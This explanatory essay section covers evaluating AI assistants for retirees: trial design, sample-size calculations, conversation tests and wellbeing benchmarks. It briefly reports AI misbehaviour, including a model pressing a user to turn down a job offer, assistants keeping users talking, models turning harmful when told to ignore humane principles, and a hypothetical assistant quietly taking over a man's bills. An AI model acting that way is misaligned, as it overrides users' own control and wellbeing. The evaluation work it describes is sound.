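The control group, which plays word games, helps separate the assistant's effect from the effects of having a new device and the researchers' attention. The human support group shows how much people benefit when a person asks them the same questions. Without that group, researchers could find that the assistant helps more than word games but miss that a phone call helps much more.

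Everyone would name their aims before learning which group they were in. To limit chance findings, the researchers would choose one main outcome in advance, perhaps CASP-19 at 12 months. They would measure outcomes at the start and after three, six and 12 months. A year covers every season and gives the novelty time to wear off. It also covers some of the dip that many retirees go through and recover from without help. The assistant's maker shouldn't hand out or collect the questionnaires.

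After 12 months, all three kinds of support would stop for six weeks, and everyone would repeat the questionnaires and the unaided tasks. If the assistant group did worse on the tasks than the control group, but had not at the start, that would suggest dependence. If people in the assistant group felt much lower, they may have come to need the assistant's company. The researchers should tell participants about the break from the beginning and let them keep any reminders their health depends on. Afterwards, participants could have the assistant back, and the researchers should phone anyone who took the break badly.

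AI changes so fast that the results may describe an assistant nobody uses any more. This is a real drawback, but the trial would still test ways of helping, such as asking first or steering people towards each other, which should outlast any one model. The researchers could let the model improve during the year if they recorded which version each person had and when.

### How many people it would need

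The number of people depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That 80% is the trial's power. With two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² = 15.68 ÷ effect²

The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.4, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.16, or 98 people per group.

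Two groups of 98 are enough because their averages would typically differ by chance by 0.14 standard deviations, which is the square root of 2 ÷ 98. A result passes the significance test if the difference is at least 1.96 times as large, or 0.28. When the true effect is 0.4, about 80% of trials will find a difference bigger than 0.28.

But 98 people per group is enough only if the average person in the trial gains 0.4. About a quarter of retirees struggle. If they gain 0.4 and nobody else gains anything, the average gain is 0.1. The trial then needs 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group, which is 16 times as many.

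Researchers can avoid most of that increase by choosing whom to enrol. The assistant in the earlier example, whose guesses were right 80% of the time, flagged 35 of every 100 retirees, and 20 of those 35 were really struggling. In a trial of people flagged this way, the average effect would be 20 ÷ 35 × 0.4, or about 0.23.

| Who takes part | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
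| Only people who can gain 0.4 | 0.40 | 98 |
| People flagged by a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.23 | 300 |
| All recent retirees | 0.10 | 1,570 |

Three groups of 300 make 900 people, and the researchers would have to screen about 2,600 to find them. If a quarter dropped out, they would have to enrol 400 per group to finish with 300. At the Hong Kong telephone trial's dropout rate of 61%, they would need about 770 per group.

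Even then, the trial could probably show only whether the assistant and the volunteers each did better than the word games. Detecting a difference of just 0.1 between the assistant and the volunteers would again take 1,570 people per group, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not mean that the assistant was as good as a person.

Enrolling only people who seem to be struggling has another drawback, because most of an assistant's users would be more like Ruth. The researchers should add a smaller group of contented retirees and check whether the assistant annoys them or makes them doubt that they are happy.

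### Tests of conversations

Testers can find many faults in a few minutes, without running a trial. They can change one fact in a question about pensions and see whether the advice changes, or say goodbye and see whether the assistant tries to keep them talking. They can also tell it, in Ruth's words, that retirement suits them, and check that it doesn't offer to help them find a new purpose.

A few attempts at each test aren't enough. If an assistant gets something wrong one time in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the fault won't appear in five attempts. That chance falls to 12% with 20 attempts and 4% with 30.

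Researchers have published larger sets of tests, called benchmarks. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote one for human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. It covers six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. For each behaviour, they sent 500 simulated requests to 25 models. Another model marked every answer, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault. Average scores ranged from 24% for clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' unusual values. Most of those models are now old, and four of the newest scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions.

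The most recent scores come from Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 benchmarks into 809 descriptions of helpful or harmful behaviour. A model playing the user held conversations of up to six exchanges with each of ten recent models, often pressing hard for the wrong kind of help. Another model then judged the transcripts.

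Besides Sturgeon and colleagues' work, they drew on two other wellbeing benchmarks. HumaneBench tests whether chatbots protect their users' wellbeing or just try to hold their attention. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven aspects of a good life, including money and meaning, according to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). The table gives the average for the ten models, and higher is better in both columns.

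| What the conversations tested | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69% | 53% |
| Agency and purpose | 56% | 44% |
| Learning and skills | 46% | 16% |
| Social relationships | 67% | 54% |
| Career and finance | 64% | 65% |
| Items based on HumanAgencyBench | 73% | 46% |
| Items based on HumaneBench | 64% | 34% |
| Items based on the Flourishing AI Benchmark | 80% | 54% |

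Models were best at providing information and comfort, and worst at leaving people to think for themselves. In one conversation, a user was weighing a dull but secure job against a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began with useful questions about money and how easily the user could reverse the move. When the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, it said, "Turn down this offer." It later admitted that it had sounded too certain. A test with only one question would have shown the useful opening but not how the model responded to pressure.

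These percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The scores also depend on an AI judge. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts often disagreed among themselves.

The evidence has bigger gaps for retirees. The simulated users were teenagers or adults aged 18 and over, with no separate results for older people. Six exchanges are too few to show what happens after six months. The tests also covered models without the memory and settings of finished products. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more independent.

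The right answer is also debatable. Sturgeon and colleagues mark a model down for making an important decision when the user asks it to. That is reasonable if the model orders someone to quit a job. But if Tom asks what it thinks of an offer, an opinion with reasons respects him more than a list of considerations does. A company could also raise its score by making its assistant evasive. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against trying to maximise their scores.

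A benchmark written for older people has the opposite problem. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent ten models 500 requests they considered risky for an older person, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. An answer counts as safe only if it avoids harm and explicitly acknowledges an age-related vulnerability. If Ruth asked about the light and the assistant told her to turn off the power, wait for daylight and get someone to hold the ladder, that answer might fail because it didn't mention her age.

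Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers 90% of the time and GPT-5.1 56%. About two thirds of GPT-5.1's failures met one of the two requirements but not the other, so some of them may have been sensible answers that didn't bring up age. Fan and colleagues warn against patronising language, but their scoring could encourage it. The benchmark is more useful for finding answers that fail both requirements, as 14% of GPT-5.1's answers did.

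### Whose goals count

All of these measures depend on someone having decided what the assistant is for. Suppose Claire buys one for her father Walter, the 79-year-old who paid his electricity bill twice. She wants to worry less, he wants to keep running his own affairs, and the company wants her to renew the subscription. If the assistant quietly took over all his bills, Claire and the company would probably be happy, but Walter would have lost some of the control he wanted to keep.

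Zubatiy and colleagues met the same difficulty when they found that each person involved defined success differently. Some relatives felt relief once they had set up a useful function, even if the person they cared for never spoke to the device. The researchers had deliberately treated each relative and the person they cared for as a single unit, which captures that kind of benefit but can hide a gain for one person at the other's expense. For example, if Claire's worry improves by three points and Walter's sense of control falls by one, their average score improves by one.

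Walter's goals should come first because the assistant is changing his life. Claire's relief matters too, and researchers should report it separately so that readers can see whether it left him worse off. Two recent benchmarks of advice to carers use a similar standard. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) checks whether answers about dementia care treat the person's wellbeing as central and warn against measures meant mainly to relieve pressure on staff. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests whether models give inappropriate advice when a simulated carer pushes for it.

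Fan and colleagues' safeguards, by contrast, let families and institutions write the rules. For example, a care home could restrict help with financial decisions. Residents who can still make those decisions should have the final say. If Walter later becomes unable to set goals, the best guide is what he said he wanted while he still could.

People's own goals can be a weak measure of help because people may aim too low. After months of rejections, Tom might say he just wants to get through the week. An assistant could help him do that without improving his life much. Researchers can guard against this by also using a standard scale such as CASP-19, and by asking him again after six months whether his goals still fit.

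The company's goals affect the results even when nobody mentions them. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes how 15 models performed on HumaneBench under different instructions. Many did better when told to put humane principles first, but most became harmful when told to disregard them. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, because the company writes the product's instructions. Outside testers should test the version that customers get and retest it when the company changes those instructions.
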